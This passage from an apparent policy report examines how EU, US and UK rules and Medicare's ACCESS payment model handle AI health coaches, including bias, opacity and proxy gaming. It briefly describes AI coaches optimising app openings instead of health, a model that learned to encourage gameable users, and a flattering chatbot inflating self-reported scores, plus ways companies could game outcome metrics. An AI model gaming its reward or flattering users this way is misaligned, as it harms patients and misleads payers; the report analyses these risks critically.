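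The EU's AI Act also applies to some wellness tools. Since February 2025, it has banned AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans AI that harmfully exploits people's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. A notification that calls someone lazy would probably not fall under these bans, but a coach that used false health warnings to frighten people into dangerous fasting might. Software that learned to encourage gameable users, like the Williams model, is a harder case because lawyers could dispute whether it manipulated anyone "purposefully".

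The Act's duties for high-risk systems will apply to the insomnia coach if device law requires an independent assessment, but giving health advice is not enough to make them apply to the wellness version. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that a regulation amending the Act took effect on 27 July 2026. The amendment delayed these duties for AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. *EU AI Omnibus* confirms that these products include medical devices. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, have until 2 December 2027.

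From August 2028, the coach's maker will have to examine its data for bias, keep logs and allow for human oversight. If the coach keeps learning, the maker will also have to reduce the risk that biased outputs distort its future data, for example when annoyed users leave and the coach learns from those who stay. Companies sometimes need sensitive personal data to check for bias, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments widen the legal basis for using it.

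Two of the Act's documentation duties partly address the problem of proxies. A maker must state what the system is designed to optimise and set out its assumptions about what the data measure. An inspector could therefore learn from the documents that a coaching app optimises how often users open it, on the assumption that this improves their sleep. The duties do not specifically require a study showing that the assumption is true.

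The British medicines regulator's 2025 guidance on digital mental health tools covers both the tools' purpose and how much they do. British and American officials were still discussing better frameworks for generative AI in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. The World Health Organization's non-binding 2024 guidance on large multimodal models recommends that governments require independent audits of widely used models, with published results that show effects by characteristics such as age, race and disability.

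### Does any rule test the reward?

None of these rules requires every maker to prove that the number its software optimises tracks health.

| Rule | Bias | Opacity | Proxy gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA wellness policy | Validation of clinical-style readings, but not by group | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| FDA device review and change plans | Representative data and bias reduction | FDA sees planned changes | Covered if the evidence measures health |
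| FTC rules on deception | Only if claims mislead | Only if an omission misleads | Covered if the company advertises a health benefit |
| State chatbot laws | Little | Disclosure that the user is talking to AI | Little |
| AI Act's manipulation ban | Exploitation of some vulnerable groups | Deceptive techniques | Only with significant harm |
| AI Act's high-risk duties, from August 2028 | Checks on data and learning | Records and stated objective | Written assumptions, but no specific proof |

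Device review offers the best protection in practice. A company that claims its software treats insomnia should have to show that patients' insomnia improves, and software that only increased app openings would fail. But the evidence covers the product as a whole, as in the Sweetch trial, so reviewers can miss a flaw in the reward the software optimises.

### The case for light rules and the case against

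Companies argue that heavy regulation would keep useful tools from people who have no other help. At FDA's November 2025 meeting, Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a chatbot called Ash for stress and relationship problems, said existing rules already handle the main risks of wellness tools. He said Ash repeatedly tells users it cannot diagnose them. The head of CooperSoft said regulatory costs burden small companies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) adds that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access and discourage investment.

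Critics at the meeting replied that people do not stay within the categories. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research said that a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis, and that patients who avoid therapy are unlikely to heed warnings. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer group, wanted companies to examine drift before sale. He also warned that FDA authorisation can protect companies, because injured people may then find it harder to seek redress.

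The case for light rules is convincing for step counters and bedtime reminders, because they can do little harm and a full device review could cost more than a small company earns. The case is much weaker for a chat coach that gives personal advice to anyone who writes to it, including people with chest pain or an eating disorder. Those conversations are not low-risk, even if the coach is labelled a wellness product. Requiring makers of such coaches to report serious injuries would be a modest first step, and would begin to provide figures that user complaints cannot.

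### Paying for measured outcomes

A subscription app earns money as long as people keep paying, whether or not they get healthier. In July 2026, Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, began a ten-year test of paying for results, called the ACCESS model. *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*, from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, explains that full payment depends on measurable results, such as better control of blood pressure. CMS (2025) introduced the model because payment had not kept pace with care that uses technology.

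The sleep and exercise coach could form part of a programme for people with early heart and metabolic risks. CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* sets the maximum payment for each of these patients at $360 in the first year, of which Medicare pays $288 and the patient owes the rest. Medicare pays $24 a month until it has paid $144, then withholds the other $144 until it has checked the results. An organisation can earn the full amount if at least 50% of its patients meet all their required targets, but it can still lose money if too many patients get substitute care elsewhere.

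| Measure | How a patient meets the target |
|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure | Below 130 mmHg, or a fall of 15 |
| Weight | A body mass index below 30 with no more than 5% weight gain, or a 5% loss |
| HbA1c, for people with prediabetes | Below 6.5% |
| LDL cholesterol, for people with abnormal blood fats | Below 100 mg/dL, or a fall of 30 |

These measures reflect health much more closely than app openings do, and companies cannot rely on patients' own reports for blood pressure or blood tests. Targets based on each person's starting point reduce the incentive to avoid the sickest patients. Patients who drop out still count in the success rate, so a company cannot improve its rate by driving away people who are struggling.

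But companies can game the new numbers too. Suppose a patient's true blood pressure stays at 150 all year, and readings vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 10. If the starting reading was 150, a single final reading has about a 7% chance of being at least 15 lower. A company that takes readings on five separate days and submits only the lowest has a 29% chance of recording a success. Auditors can check for this by requiring every reading the device took.

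Companies could also exploit timing in the mental health programme, because they can submit final scores up to 180 days early and a later relapse does not cancel the success. Someone who starts with a depression score of 12 could reach 7 after six months, count as a success, and be back at 13 by the end of the year. Patients report these scores themselves, so a flattering chatbot might also improve their scores more than their mental health. CMS collects later scores for monitoring and audits, but does not use them to reverse the result.

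The 50% threshold can also hide bias. If 50 of 80 patients with good internet access meet their targets and none of the 20 with poor access do, the company still reaches the threshold. Once it expects to reach 50%, this part of the formula gives it no reason to help anyone else. CMS plans to publish each organisation's risk-adjusted results, and this may give companies another reason to keep improving. Results broken down by group would show whether patients with poor access were missing their targets.

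A successful result also does not prove that the software helped. A patient might meet the blood pressure target because a doctor prescribed a new tablet. The patient still benefits, and Medicare may reasonably pay for the whole service. But a company that trains its AI coach on those payments could reward messages that just happened to come before the prescription.
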